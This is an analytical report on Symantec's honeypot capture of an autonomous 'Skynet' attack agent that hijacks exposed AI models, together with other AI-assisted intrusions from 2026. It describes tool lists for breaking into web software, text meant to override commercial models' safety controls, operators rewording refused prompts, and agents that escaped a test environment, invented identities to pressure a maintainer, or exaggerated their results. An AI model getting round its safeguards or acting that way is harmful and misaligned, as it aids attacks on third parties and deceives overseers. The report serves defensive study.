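Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company needed 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 Mandiant figure that the paper cites. Large file transfers and new model servers can also look like ordinary AI work, which makes them harder for defenders to spot. The success rates apply only to the models tested. The worm's model was about a year old when the paper appeared, and stronger models would probably write code with fewer errors.

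### What others had published before Symantec

Poireault reports that Symantec's researchers consider the captured agent important because it combines techniques into one agent that directs itself. They do not present any of these techniques as new. Zenity and Sysdig had already captured the instructions of attack tools that strangers had connected to open models, and Zenity had recorded an operator choosing a real target.

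Zenity's overview mentions an earlier use of an agent in the search for models. A Codex user accidentally sent a working session through one of Zenity's decoys, and the session contained a scanner for open LiteLLM gateways across the internet and results it had already collected. By 20 October 2026 the security company Sekoia had published another honeypot case, in which an intruder stole credentials from a decoy server for building AI agents and tried to misuse the agent on it.

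None of these accounts describes a single agent instructed both to find models to hijack and to use them to attack other people's systems. None of them shows a hijacked model directing a successful break-in against a real victim.

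## What Symantec's decoy captured in summer 2026

In summer 2026 Symantec's honeypot received instructions that gave one agent both jobs. Nearly everything about the agent in the company's report, by Priti More and Susmit Yenkar, comes from a single request. A day later a second request, possibly from the same operators, brought a mining script.

### The honeypot and its traffic

The honeypot posed as an AI service that anyone could use without logging in. It stored each request and acted on none of them. In *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* ("One order, 100,000 actions"), an article for the Russian security-news site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) points out that this let the researchers study the commands without anyone else being attacked. It also meant that they saw less of the agent at work. A honeypot with a working model could have shown which tools the agent used first and how it dealt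 with failure, but Symantec would then have been helping to plan break-ins.

The operators revealed so much because an agent's program has to send its full instructions to whatever model it uses. An operator could first check that the model is real, as one scanning tool did in the Raspberry Pi experiment Kaspersky describes, but would still have to send the full instructions once the agent started work.

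By the time Symantec published its report, the honeypot had logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Markovic reports that most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen API keys, or probes for exposed settings files. Attackers request settings files from all kinds of web servers, hoping to find passwords, so an ordinary website would have received some of these probes too.

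The captured agent may have produced very little of the traffic, as Antipov points out in a second article, *Нейросети начали сбиваться в банды и взламывать все подряд* (2026). The headline translates roughly as "Neural networks have begun forming gangs and hacking everything in sight", but the article doesn't describe any models working together.

"Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 addresses, so the average address sent about six requests at most. The average on the Danish researchers' decoys was 104. Symantec's totals could reflect many people visiting briefly or fewer people who kept changing addresses.

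*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) breaks similar traffic down further. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, which collects such data for its fraud-detection models, put 14 decoys online in late October, around the time Symantec's report appeared. Each imitated Ollama, LiteLLM or vLLM, which are programs for running models on a server. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Roughly three quarters of the requests only checked what was on the server, such as the list of models or the software version. Only about 680 of the addresses (6%) sent a request for a model to generate anything.

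If Symantec's visitors behaved the same way, very few sent a prompt that could show what they wanted a model for. A honeypot can therefore run for months and collect a lot of scanning but only a handful of instructions like these.

### The agent's goal and tools

The agent's instructions were to look for vulnerable servers, break in through common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptominers without the owners noticing. Markovic and Poireault say it also searches for more models to hijack. It can't have found its first model that way, because the program can't plan anything without one. The operators probably used a conventional scanner to find one, or started with a model of their own.

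The secrets the agent was supposed to collect included API keys, and a stolen key to a commercial model could give the operators another model to run the agent on. The intruders Sysdig watched in 2024 took a similar route from a Laravel server to a cloud account with access to Claude.

The request contained about 74 tool definitions. Markovic, Poireault and Antipov each describe some of them:

| Purpose | What the tools were for |
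|---|---|
| Finding targets | Scanning the internet for reachable servers and checking them for weaknesses |
| Attacking web software | Breaking into servers that use Django, Flask, Werkzeug, Laravel or Next.js, all used to build websites; Jupyter or VS Code, used to write and run code; or Supabase, a database service for apps |
| Copying databases | Downloading the contents of exposed databases, including data that applications handle through Prisma, a database toolkit |
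| Collecting credentials | Finding passwords and keys, for example in settings files |
| Controlling captured machines | Running commands remotely and managing a botnet, a network of infected computers under an attacker's control |

One of the tools for attacking web software used server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a vulnerable server to fetch something for them. The server may be able to open local files or internal pages that outsiders can't reach, so a weakness in a public website can expose the systems behind it.

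Jupyter and VS Code are attractive targets for a different reason. Both let users run code, so an intruder who finds an unprotected copy on a server may not need to exploit a flaw. Leaving one unprotected is much the same mistake as leaving a model open to outsiders. The intruder in Sysdig's May case also started with a program of this type, marimo, though he did exploit a flaw.

The code behind these definitions stayed with the operators, so Symantec could read what each tool was supposed to do but couldn't test it.

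Markovic adds that the prompt's summary of its tools listed only a handful. An agent's program usually attaches the definitions automatically, but someone has to write the summary, so the operators may have kept adding tools without updating it. The 74 definitions, like the 150 HexStrike definitions that Zenity Labs recorded in March, show which tools the operators had connected to their agent but give little evidence of which ones they had used.

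The ready-made tools also reduce the model's work. If a scan finds a server running Django, the model only has to choose the Django tool and fill in the server's address. A conventional script could make that choice just as well. A model is more useful when the results are hard to predict, such as when the agent has to pick the valuable parts out of a stolen file or decide what to try after a failure.

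This design makes it easier to get by with a weak model, which suits operators who depend on whatever models other people leave open. Faulty code caused most of the worm's failures to gain control, and a model that chooses from prepared tools doesn't have to write that code. It can still choose badly or misread a result.

The instructions were also meant to stop commercial models from refusing, so the operators seem to have expected that some of their hijacked models would be commercial.

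The tools leave less doubt about the operators' intentions than the earlier cases did. Strix and HexStrike have legitimate uses, and the tool that Sysdig observed in June attacked only practice targets. But a penetration tester has no reason to manage a botnet or hide a cryptominer on a client's server.

### "Skynet" mode and the three earlier attempts

The operators called one part of the instructions "Skynet", after the AI that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films. In it, they told the model to use its tools without asking permission and to keep finding servers, infecting them and installing miners. According to Antipov, the agent was also supposed to return to earlier targets. This makes sense for mining, because the income stops when an owner removes the miner. The agent was limited to 100,000 steps.

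An instruction like this can't remove human approval by itself, because the program that runs an agent's tools is often what pauses to ask the user about a risky command, whatever the model has requested. The operators would have had to turn off any such pause in their own software, which the honeypot had no access to.

Hijacking suits this plan because mining on an ordinary computer earns little, and an agent may need many model requests to take one over. An operator who paid for those requests could easily spend more than the miner earned. With a hijacked model, the operator doesn't pay for them, so even a poor target may be worth attacking.

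The request also included some of the agent's history. Antipov reports that the agent had tried three times to find weaknesses in a legal training platform and had found nothing it could use. Agents' programs resend earlier results, so the history suggests that the agent had already been running on another model. This evidence is not conclusive, because the operators controlled the text and could have edited it.

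The choice of target suggests that Symantec may have caught the agent while its operators were still testing it. The tool that Sysdig observed in June was also at that stage. Three attempts on one platform are too few to tell whether the agent was bad at finding weaknesses or the platform had none.

### The mining script

A day after the agent's instructions arrived, the honeypot received a request, from a different address, to decode a string described only as a command to run. Symantec's researchers decoded the string and found a script for installing XMRig, a free program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. Ordinary processors can mine Monero, so an attacker doesn't need machines with expensive GPUs.

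The script downloaded XMRig and, if necessary, built it from source code on the infected machine. It gave the miner an inconspicuous name and erased logs to make it harder to find. Mining pools are groups of miners that combine their computing power and share the proceeds. The script could switch between four of them if one stopped working or closed the attacker's account.

Markovic reports that the script appears to have been written for camera servers. It looked for folders belonging to go2rtc, a video-streaming program used in surveillance and smart-home systems. The folder names make this a reasonable guess, but they don't show that anyone had infected a camera server.

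The reason for sending such a script to a model is less obvious. A model without tools would only have returned the decoded text. The sender may have hoped that the model could run commands on its own server, in which case the script would have installed the miner there. Visitors to the Danish decoys also tried to install cryptominers on the machines they reached. Or the sender's own agent may have been using the model to work out a command for another machine.

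The evidence connecting the script to the captured agent is weak. Both involved hidden mining, and they reached the same honeypot a day apart. Markovic calls the second address "rotated", which implies that the same operators switched to it, but he gives no evidence for this. Poireault and Antipov describe the script only as a separate request.

The timing is only weak evidence that the two requests are linked. Even if the honeypot had been running for a whole year, 127,000 requests would average about 350 a day, so hundreds of unrelated requests could have arrived between the two. XMRig is also a common choice among criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. A payment address that appeared in both requests, or a tool definition that matched the script, would be a stronger link, but none of the three journalists reports either. They also don't list go2rtc among the software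 that the agent's tools target. The script is therefore weak evidence that the agent's operators planned to attack camera servers.

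## What the October 2026 report shows and what it leaves unproven

Symantec claims that the captured agent's attacks are autonomous, that they mark a shift in how attackers use AI, that such an agent lowers the skill attackers need, and that the victim pays for the model. The claim about payment has the best evidence. The claim about autonomy needs the most care, because readers can easily read it as a description of attacks that happened.

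### Autonomous attacks

The case for autonomy rests on the operators' instructions. The operators told the model to pick targets, break in and install miners without asking anyone, and they gave it tools for each job. Few people would assemble 74 tools for something they didn't mean to use, so the instructions and tools are good evidence of what the operators wanted.

The honeypot provides poor evidence of what the agent can do, because it ran none of the tools and, according to Antipov, replied with a standard message. Two days after Symantec published its report, Antipov wrote that there was still no confirmation of a successful break-in at a real target.

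The only results in the request came from the three failed attempts on a training platform. Antipov, writing in Russian, uses a word for "legal" that means lawful, so the platform was more likely a site for practising hacking with permission than one for teaching law. Practice sites usually contain weaknesses for their users to find, so an agent that found none in three attempts would not be very impressive. But the agent may have been probing the site itself rather than its exercises. Antipov also suggests that the history of these attempts could have encouraged the model to continue the job. If the operators included it for that reason, it may not record real attempts.

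The 100,000 steps are the maximum the agent is allowed to take. Knudsen (2026), in *«Skynet»-agent kaprer KI-modeller og kan utføre 100.000 steg helt uten mennesker*, presents them as an ability. The Norwegian headline means that the agent "can carry out 100,000 steps entirely without humans". Programs that run agents usually have a step limit to stop a confused model from repeating itself indefinitely at its owner's expense. The operators set the limit so high that it hardly restricts the agent, but that doesn't show the agent could do useful work for that long.

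If each step took 20 seconds, a full run would last just over 23 days. Many exposed servers don't stay online that long, so the agent would have to keep finding replacements. The tool that Sysdig observed in June ran for eight and a half hours in its first session, while its author was still changing it. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested ran for seven days without human help, which makes an unattended run of several weeks conceivable. But the worm had many copies working at once, on a network where every machine had a flaw it could exploit.

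Better evidence may exist elsewhere. The owner of a real hijacked model might have saved requests containing the same instructions, followed by the results of successful break-ins. Investigators might also find the agent's tools on a machine it had captured. Without such evidence, it is accurate to say that the operators designed the agent for autonomous attacks, but not that it has carried any out.

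### A shift in how attackers use AI

According to Poireault, Symantec's researchers concluded that the activity "marks a shift in how attackers are using AI". They mean that the operators built a model into an attack tool, whereas others had tried to trick public chatbots into misbehaving. They concede that none of the individual techniques is new and base their claim on the combination.

The shift they describe had begun well before the summer of 2026. The group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 had built its attack program around a model, though it used its own accounts. The operator who connected Strix to one of Zenity's decoys in March 2026 was relying on a stranger's model and had named a real target. Zenity Labs notes that earlier reports had described attackers using HexStrike, and that its own case was new because the model behind it was hijacked. Sysdig called the June tool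 the newest evolution of LLMjacking because its operator used an exposed model as the tool's "brain". Symantec described the same arrangement four months later, using the term "reasoning engine".

The captured agent's operators wanted it to find more models as well as attack other people's servers. A key stolen in one break-in could give the agent access to a model for the next, so it might keep running even if owners closed the endpoints it was using one after another. That would make it harder to stop than the tools Zenity and Sysdig saw, whose operators had to find a new model themselves. So far, this cycle has appeared only in the agent's instructions.

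The operators were also trying to trick models, so the contrast Symantec draws between this agent and tricking chatbots is less sharp than it sounds. The agent's instructions included layers of text meant to override commercial models' safety controls, which saved the operators from repeating the attempt by hand.

One capture can't establish a shift in how attackers work, because that depends partly on how many of them have changed. *Hunting for AI Hackers* describes an earlier experiment that found few possible attack agents. It used a honeypot that imitated an ordinary server controlled by typed commands. The researchers tested for AI visitors by planting instructions that a language model might follow but a conventional program would ignore, and by timing the visitors' responses. In three months they recorded 7,584,034 interactions. Eight visitors passed the first test, and only one also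 passed the second. The researchers put the share of AI attacks at about 0.0001%, counting all eight visitors. The share would be about one-eighth of that if only the confirmed agent were counted.

More recent evidence, some of the best of it published after the October report, points to rapid growth in AI-assisted attacks. In *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, published on 12 November 2026, Symantec reports investigating dozens of these attacks since May, most of them in September. In the retailer attack, however, the timing suggests that a person was passing commands and results between a model and the victim's server. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, did track campaigns in which attackers deployed autonomous agents. Together these findings are good evidence that attackers are using more AI, but they don't show that many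 have moved to agents that run on hijacked models, like the captured one.

### Whether attackers need less skill

Symantec's researchers argue that an agent like this lets less skilled people run a broad campaign. "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work", they wrote in their report. This is plausible because someone who breaks into web servers by hand has to recognise the software on each one, know which weaknesses it might have, choose a tool and work out what to do when the tool fails. In the captured agent, the model makes those choices.

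Building the agent takes considerable skill, so it helps less skilled attackers only if its makers sell it, rent it out or lose control of it. Less skilled attackers also already have alternatives such as HexStrike, which is free and, according to Zenity Labs, now comes packaged in Kali Linux, an operating system that many security testers use. The captured agent adds criminal features such as botnet controls, but much of the drop in the skill attackers need happened before Symantec's honeypot caught it.

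The argument also assumes that the hijacked model can carry out the attack. A honeypot without a model can't test this, and the models on exposed servers vary enormously. The most common ones in SentinelLABS' survey had 8 to 14 billion parameters. Palisade's experiments give a rough idea of what a somewhat larger model can do. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, gained full control of a server designed to be easy to break into in 28 of 48 runs. A model half that size would probably do worse, although with ready-made tools it wouldn't have to write code.

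Small models may also be unable to read the agent's full request. The request is long because it contains 74 tool definitions, and a model running on modest hardware can often read only a limited amount of text at once. If the server cuts off the rest, the model may never receive some of the tool definitions, or even the goal.

However, freely downloadable models are improving. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found in 2025 that they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at cyberattack tasks. The gap had narrowed in a later evaluation, even though the leading models had improved rapidly up to February 2026. The institute warns that this doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the larger jumps that came later with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The best downloadable models also need expensive hardware, which most people who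 leave an Ollama server open probably don't have.

An attacker with a stolen key can reach much stronger models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the best measure of how strong. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, has better security controls than the institute's earlier simulation of a small company, and its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title broke into it without human help in every run they completed, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on the small, weakly defended network.

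The attacks were also cheap. The institute puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The test conditions made the job easier in several ways. Nobody was defending the network, so clumsy actions that would have alerted a security team had no consequences. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which matters most for judging how useful a stolen key is, because a thief who uses a customer's key normally gets the same version as the customer, safeguards included. The thief then has to keep the model from refusing through hundreds or thousands of requests,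 any of which the provider may notice. The captured instructions show that the operators had prepared for refusals, but the honeypot couldn't show whether their preparations would have worked. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

Tests by the AI-security company Irregular were less one-sided, even for the same generation of models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware, where the model has to find weaknesses that nobody has published:

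| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only approximate. It did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level except the highest, where neither model solved any challenges.

The captured agent's job required much less than this. Its operators wanted it to search the internet for common web software with known kinds of weakness, and it could move on whenever an attack failed. A mediocre model can occasionally succeed at that, which is enough when the operators pay nothing for each step. Symantec's claim about skill is therefore most convincing for attacks on large numbers of neglected servers. An unskilled operator trying to break into a particular well-defended company would need one of the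 strongest models, and one that didn't refuse the task.

### What the victim pays

The operators of an agent that runs on a stolen key pay nothing for tokens, and an illustrative example shows roughly what they save. Suppose the agent uses all 100,000 steps, and at each one sends the model 20,000 tokens and receives 500. That makes 2 billion tokens sent and 50 million received. At assumed prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, the owner of the key would owe:

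2,000 × $3 + 50 × $15 = $6,750

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed prices and prompt length. At the Claude 2 prices that Sysdig used in 2024, $8 per million input tokens and $24 per million output tokens, the same run would cost $17,200. Most of the bill is for text the agent sends to the model, so long instructions are expensive. If the opening prompt were as long as the Strix instructions that Zenity captured, about 35,000 tokens, the run would cost at least $11,250 at the lower prices. Discounts for repeated text would reduce all of these figures.

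The example also assumes that the agent's program keeps trimming the history. If the program sent the full history with every request and each step added 500 tokens, the request at step 100,000 would contain about 50 million tokens. That is far more than an ordinary endpoint accepts, so the run would fail before then regardless of who was paying.

At $6,750, each step costs just under seven cents. If an attack on one server takes 300 steps, the model costs about $20 per server, whether or not the attack succeeds. A cryptominer hidden on an ordinary machine may not earn that much before the machine's owner removes it. But an attacker who hopes to extort a large company could easily afford $20, or the $168 that the institute's median run cost. He would value a hijacked model mainly because it hides his identity and leaves him with no account to lose.

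The owner of a self-hosted model gets no bill for tokens. If the computer draws 500 watts and each step takes 20 seconds, the 23-day run would use about 280 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs around $40 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner also loses the use of the machine while it is busy, which may be the larger loss for a business. So Symantec is right that the victim pays in both cases, but someone whose key is stolen could pay more than a hundred times as much as someone who left a home server open.

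Even the larger sum is small compared with the charges in the worst cases of LLMjacking. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes fraudulent charges that reached $1 million at some organisations. One agent would have to use up its full allowance about 148 times to cost that much. Resellers with many customers more likely explain such bills, so the bills are a poor estimate of what a single attack agent costs its host.

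None of this includes what the agent's targets would lose. A stolen database can cost its owner far more than any number of tokens.

### Mistakes in the news coverage

The agent's operators told it to find servers, break into them and install miners, and nothing in the captured request suggests that it did anything else. The word "rogue" in Fadilpašić's headline is therefore wrong, because it usually describes an AI system that has acted against the wishes of the people in charge of it. The talk of recruited agents and of neural networks forming gangs is also wrong, because a hijacked model only answers requests and gains no goals.

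The word "rogue" does roughly fit what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, when they left a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026) describes agents that built their own network and reached the internet. In August, the UK institute disclosed that an agent had tried to add malicious code to an open-source project during a test (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). The agent invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, though nobody had told it to deceive people.

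When an agent exceeds its instructions during a test, the developer can isolate the test better and change how it trains the model. Neither measure would have affected the captured agent's operators, who wanted the break-ins. Stopping them requires closing the endpoints they use, cancelling stolen keys and protecting the servers they attack.

Le Fil IA's *Un agent IA en « mode Skynet » détourne des modèles de langage* (2026) contains several smaller errors. It attributes the "Skynet" nickname to the specialist press, but Markovic reports that the operators chose it. It also claims that the owner of the hijacked model finances an attack against himself, when he is usually financing an attack on somebody else. The article adds that the malicious requests leave from the owner's premises and make him look guilty, but the attack program, not the model, connects to the target. Le Fil IA states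 that AI agents wrote the article and that no person read it before publication.

### How far outsiders can check Symantec's claims

Symantec belongs to Broadcom, which sells security software, and alarming discoveries are good advertising, so there is reason to be more sceptical of Symantec's conclusions than of its observations. Several of the observations make the story less dramatic, such as the admission that no technique was new. In its November article about the retailer, Symantec also said it had high confidence that the attackers had used AI, only moderate confidence that a person was relaying the commands, and no idea which model they had used. The claim that the captured agent "marks a shift" is more useful for selling products than these details are, and the October report offers less evidence for it.

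Most of the companies that reported similar cases share Symantec's commercial interest. Zenity and Sysdig also sell security products, so their agreement with Symantec doesn't rule out bias, although they collected their evidence on separate systems. The Danish researchers and the AI Security Institute don't depend on such sales.

Anyone can test some of Symantec's findings by putting a decoy AI server online and seeing who uses it. Lenhard's company did this, and Sekoia did it with a copy of Flowise, a program for building AI agents. Such experiments can confirm that strangers exploit open AI systems in the way Symantec describes, but not that this particular agent exists, unless its operators send it to another decoy. Other companies that run decoys could also search their records for the same tool names or passages of instructions. A match would be much stronger evidence for the agent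 than more reports of strangers exploiting open AI systems.

Researchers could test the claim about skill without finding the operators. They could build a harmless imitation of the agent, connect it in turn to the models most common on exposed servers, and run it against practice machines. Guan and colleagues have already run a similar test with a worm and a single stronger model. Repeating that test with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and with an inexperienced person setting the goals, would show how much an unskilled attacker gains from a typical open server.

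Only Symantec has the honeypot's complete records, so outsiders have to trust its account of when the requests arrived and where they came from. The mining script might allow an independent check. If it contained a payment address, outsiders might be able to look up how much that address had earned, since many mining pools make this public. The earnings could show whether somebody had used the script successfully on real machines.

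## AI-driven attacks on real victims, April to December 2026

Only attacks on real victims can show whether the plans that decoys record would work. From the summer of 2026, several security companies published investigations of AI-driven break-ins, some of which dated back to the spring. The investigations leave little doubt that AI agents have helped intruders steal from real organisations. In most of these cases a person still directed the attack, and few of the intruders clearly relied on hijacked models.

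### Six hours in a victim's cloud

In the second quarter of 2026 an intruder looking for money broke into an organisation's cloud account and used it as a base for stealing from others. Google described the case on 8 September in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), its regular report on attackers' use of AI. CyberInsider reports that the intruder combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and text files of instructions for several agents. The agents ran scans, dealt with errors and changed network addresses without continuous human input. The intruder built and launched the operation in less than six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that thousands of credentials were stolen from other organisations in that time.

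Google could describe the prompt and the instruction files, which are much better evidence of AI use than a pattern of commands. CyberInsider doesn't say who paid for the chatbot, but the attacker used the victim's computers. The attack traffic also came from the victim's network addresses, so the targets would have traced it to an innocent company.

Google also suspects that UNC6508, a group it links to China, broke into cloud accounts to run a freely downloadable model there. The group would have stolen only computing power, since it brought its own model, and no AI company could have monitored the requests. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could do something similar.

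In May, Sophos found that an attacker had connected a device to a victim's network and was using the network to develop malware with about 12 agents. The agents worked through Cursor, a commercial coding program, and at least one ran on Claude Opus 4.5. They read published research, built attack tools and tested them on virtual machines, some of which had security products installed. They produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. Sophos estimates that the work took days instead of the usual weeks.

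A person reviewed the results and decided what to try next. The agents' documentation reported near-universal success against the security products, but Sophos's analysts found that the evidence didn't fully support this. Anthropic had seen Claude exaggerate its results similarly in 2025. The same operator later stole data and deployed ransomware, so the tools were still good enough for real use. Sophos found no sign that the malware itself contained a model.

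### Agents working alone in July

Two cases published in July involved much less supervision. The security company Sysdig named the first one JADEPUFFER and considers it the first fully documented ransomware attack that an agent ran from start to finish. According to Fidelis Security, no person issued commands between the initial access and the extortion. The agent stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data. After one failed login, it had a working fix within 31 seconds. A person could hardly have diagnosed the problem that quickly, but a script with a prepared alternative could have switched to it in that time.

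Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published the second case on 30 July. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the operator sent a single instruction over Telegram and let the agent choose its targets. The agent first looked at servers running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and judged that it probably couldn't exploit any of them. It then compared how widely ten product families were used, searched for popular attack code and settled on n8n, a program for automating office tasks. The agent's written reasoning survived, so there is little doubt that a model made these choices.

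Hyrax (2026), in a company blog post, reports that the autonomous campaigns failed and that all the confirmed harm came from the operator's manual work. He took data from three organisations and executed commands on 11 servers running marimo, the program involved in Sysdig's May case. Hyrax adds that AI providers' controls influenced which model he used for the agent. Unit 42 told IT Brew that AI attacks were still rare.

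### Prompt logs, a ransom negotiation and an exposed server

Investigators rarely get to read what an attacker asked a model to do. But programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save prompts on the user's computer, and Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, collected these logs from attackers' machines. Biasini (2026) published the analysis on 4 August in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* Some attackers were writing malicious software, others were expanding criminal operations, and a third group was looking for software flaws, in many cases perhaps to claim rewards for reporting them.

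The models' safeguards offered little protection. Most of the attackers got the models to cooperate without sophisticated techniques, and one who met resistance switched to an uncensored model. In another case, a model objected to helping someone run denial-of-service attacks, which overload websites with traffic, but only after he had built his tools.

The logs are also relevant to Symantec's claim that agents let less skilled people run broad campaigns. Novices built malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and the novices couldn't improve them. Experienced attackers got far more from the models. A novice who got an agent that already had expert tools, like the captured one, might do better than those who had to build everything themselves. Talos could study only people who left logs, so its sample probably contains too many careless attackers.

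*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2 September 2026) describes a ransomware case that Unit 42 investigated. The intruder got in through a publicly reachable programming interface, then used AI agents to map the network, search the company's code for passwords and take over the system that stored its master credentials. The attack took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that several teams of people would have needed about two weeks. The company's controls on code changes stopped the agents from planting hidden access in its cloud settings. The intruder also had the agents write the victim an 80-page report on its security weaknesses.

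In this case, the intruder used stolen cloud keys to hijack the victim company's own AI models, then used them to support his next moves. His requests could blend in with employees' normal use of the models. By then, the agents had already done much of the work while running on other leading models, so the hijacking didn't make the break-in possible.

The intruder told Unit 42 during ransom negotiations that he had used AI. He had good reason to exaggerate his abilities, but the investigators also found simultaneous calls to several models and structured files that agents used to pass information to each other. Unit 42 describes the breach as autonomous, but its diagram of the attack shows a person setting the objectives and making the important decisions.

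People kept even tighter control in a case that the security company SOCRadar reported in October, which involved affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. Affiliates break into systems using a group's software and normally share the ransom. The affiliates targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). An operator wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while the AI carried out the intrusion.

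SOCRadar learned this from a directory the affiliates had left open to the internet, which held records of 8,257 messages in 133 sessions. The affiliates reached commercial models through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account. Their use of OpenRouter doesn't show whether they bought or stole the account. They also had notes or code for exploiting the LiteLLM gateway, an attack that could have given them other people's keys, but SOCRadar lists it only as developed or referenced.

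When a model refused, the operator reworded the request. The victims' defences still mattered, and the affiliates' own logs show mixed results against companies' security software. Reused passwords helped the affiliates most. In one organisation, a single password opened the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the security management tools.

### The attack on a US retailer

Symantec's November article covers a case in which an attacker appears to have worked both with and without AI. The intruders reached a US retailer's public web server and at least six other servers, most of them databases. They first ran a few commands on the web server on 21 September 2026, then returned about 12 hours later. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* gives enough detail to compare the next two days:

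| | 22 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 110 separate actions | About 50 scripts in roughly two hours |
| Length of commands | About 45 characters on average | Median of more than 500 characters |
| Typing errors | Three, each corrected within seconds | None |
| Response to problems | Ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes | Revised earlier conclusions and tried something else |
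| Result | Security software stopped every harmful program | Gained control of another server |

The breakthrough came through SolarWinds Orion, a program the retailer used to monitor its systems. About ten minutes after first querying it, the attackers had identified an unfamiliar component for passing messages between machines, taken the secret that protected it and used it to run commands on a second server. None of the techniques was new, but the AI helped by quickly working out how to use software that the attackers probably didn't know.

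Symantec has high confidence that the attacker used AI, mainly because of comments in the scripts. Several began with a hypothesis, referred to earlier results and changed a previous conclusion before doing anything. In one, the author realised that earlier tests of a server had to be repeated from another machine, because a connection known to report false successes had distorted them. A person typing commands into a hacked server has little reason to write down such reasoning. The scripts also labelled and shortened their output, as the commands in Sysdig's May case did.

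The timing suggests that a person was copying text between the server and an AI tool. Submissions were at least seven seconds apart, with pauses of two to eight minutes before changes of strategy. An agent connected directly to the server could have worked faster. The model hasn't been identified, so it's impossible to tell whether the attackers paid for it.

The contrast between the two days is less clear than the article's title implies. Similar labelled scripts had appeared on three of the retailer's database servers on 18 September, before the attackers got stuck on the web server, so they seem to have had access to AI all along. Different members of the group may also have worked on different days, and some of the improvement could have come from a more skilled person taking over on 23 September. The comments from that day differ in style from the earlier ones, which Symantec thinks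 may mean the attackers used more than one model.

The attackers searched the shop's payment scripts for passwords and later stole credentials for the wider network. This could have been preparation for ransomware, but Symantec saw no encryption or theft of data. It also found two earlier intrusions, one in July and one in August, that shared files and infrastructure with this one but showed no signs of AI. If the same people were responsible, they may have adopted AI between August and September.

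Symantec has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them from September, and concludes that the pace has picked up sharply. But if the count ran until the article appeared in mid-November, it includes fewer attacks from October than from September. Investigations of October's attacks may have been unfinished. The company may also have found more cases because its analysts had learned what to look for.

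### November's claims of autonomous attacks

On the same day as Symantec's article, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described attacks that used Cairn, a freely available program for running AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September and gained access to or retrieved data from 10 of them. Unit 42 could not link every operation to a specific target, so these figures don't give a success rate for individual attempts.

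Google made a stronger claim four days later, when it published a new edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) and promoted it under the headline *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system at the centre of the report, which Google calls exploit_agent. It links several agents and monitors widely used software. When a vendor publishes a fix, the agents compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong, write an attack and launch it automatically, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the fix at risk.

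Data on one of the operators' servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google had the system's code, so it didn't have to infer the use of AI from the victims' records. Comments in the code were in Russian, which is Google's main evidence about who the operators were. The system used both leading commercial models and locally hosted ones. A settings file had a place for the operators' API keys, but it doesn't show whether they bought or stole them.

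Otto reports that no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. In *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, Mancini (2026) reports that Google places the threat at "Stage 5", in which models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator. Both descriptions can be right if someone set up the system and supplied its keys but didn't approve individual attacks. The captured agent's operators wanted the same arrangement.

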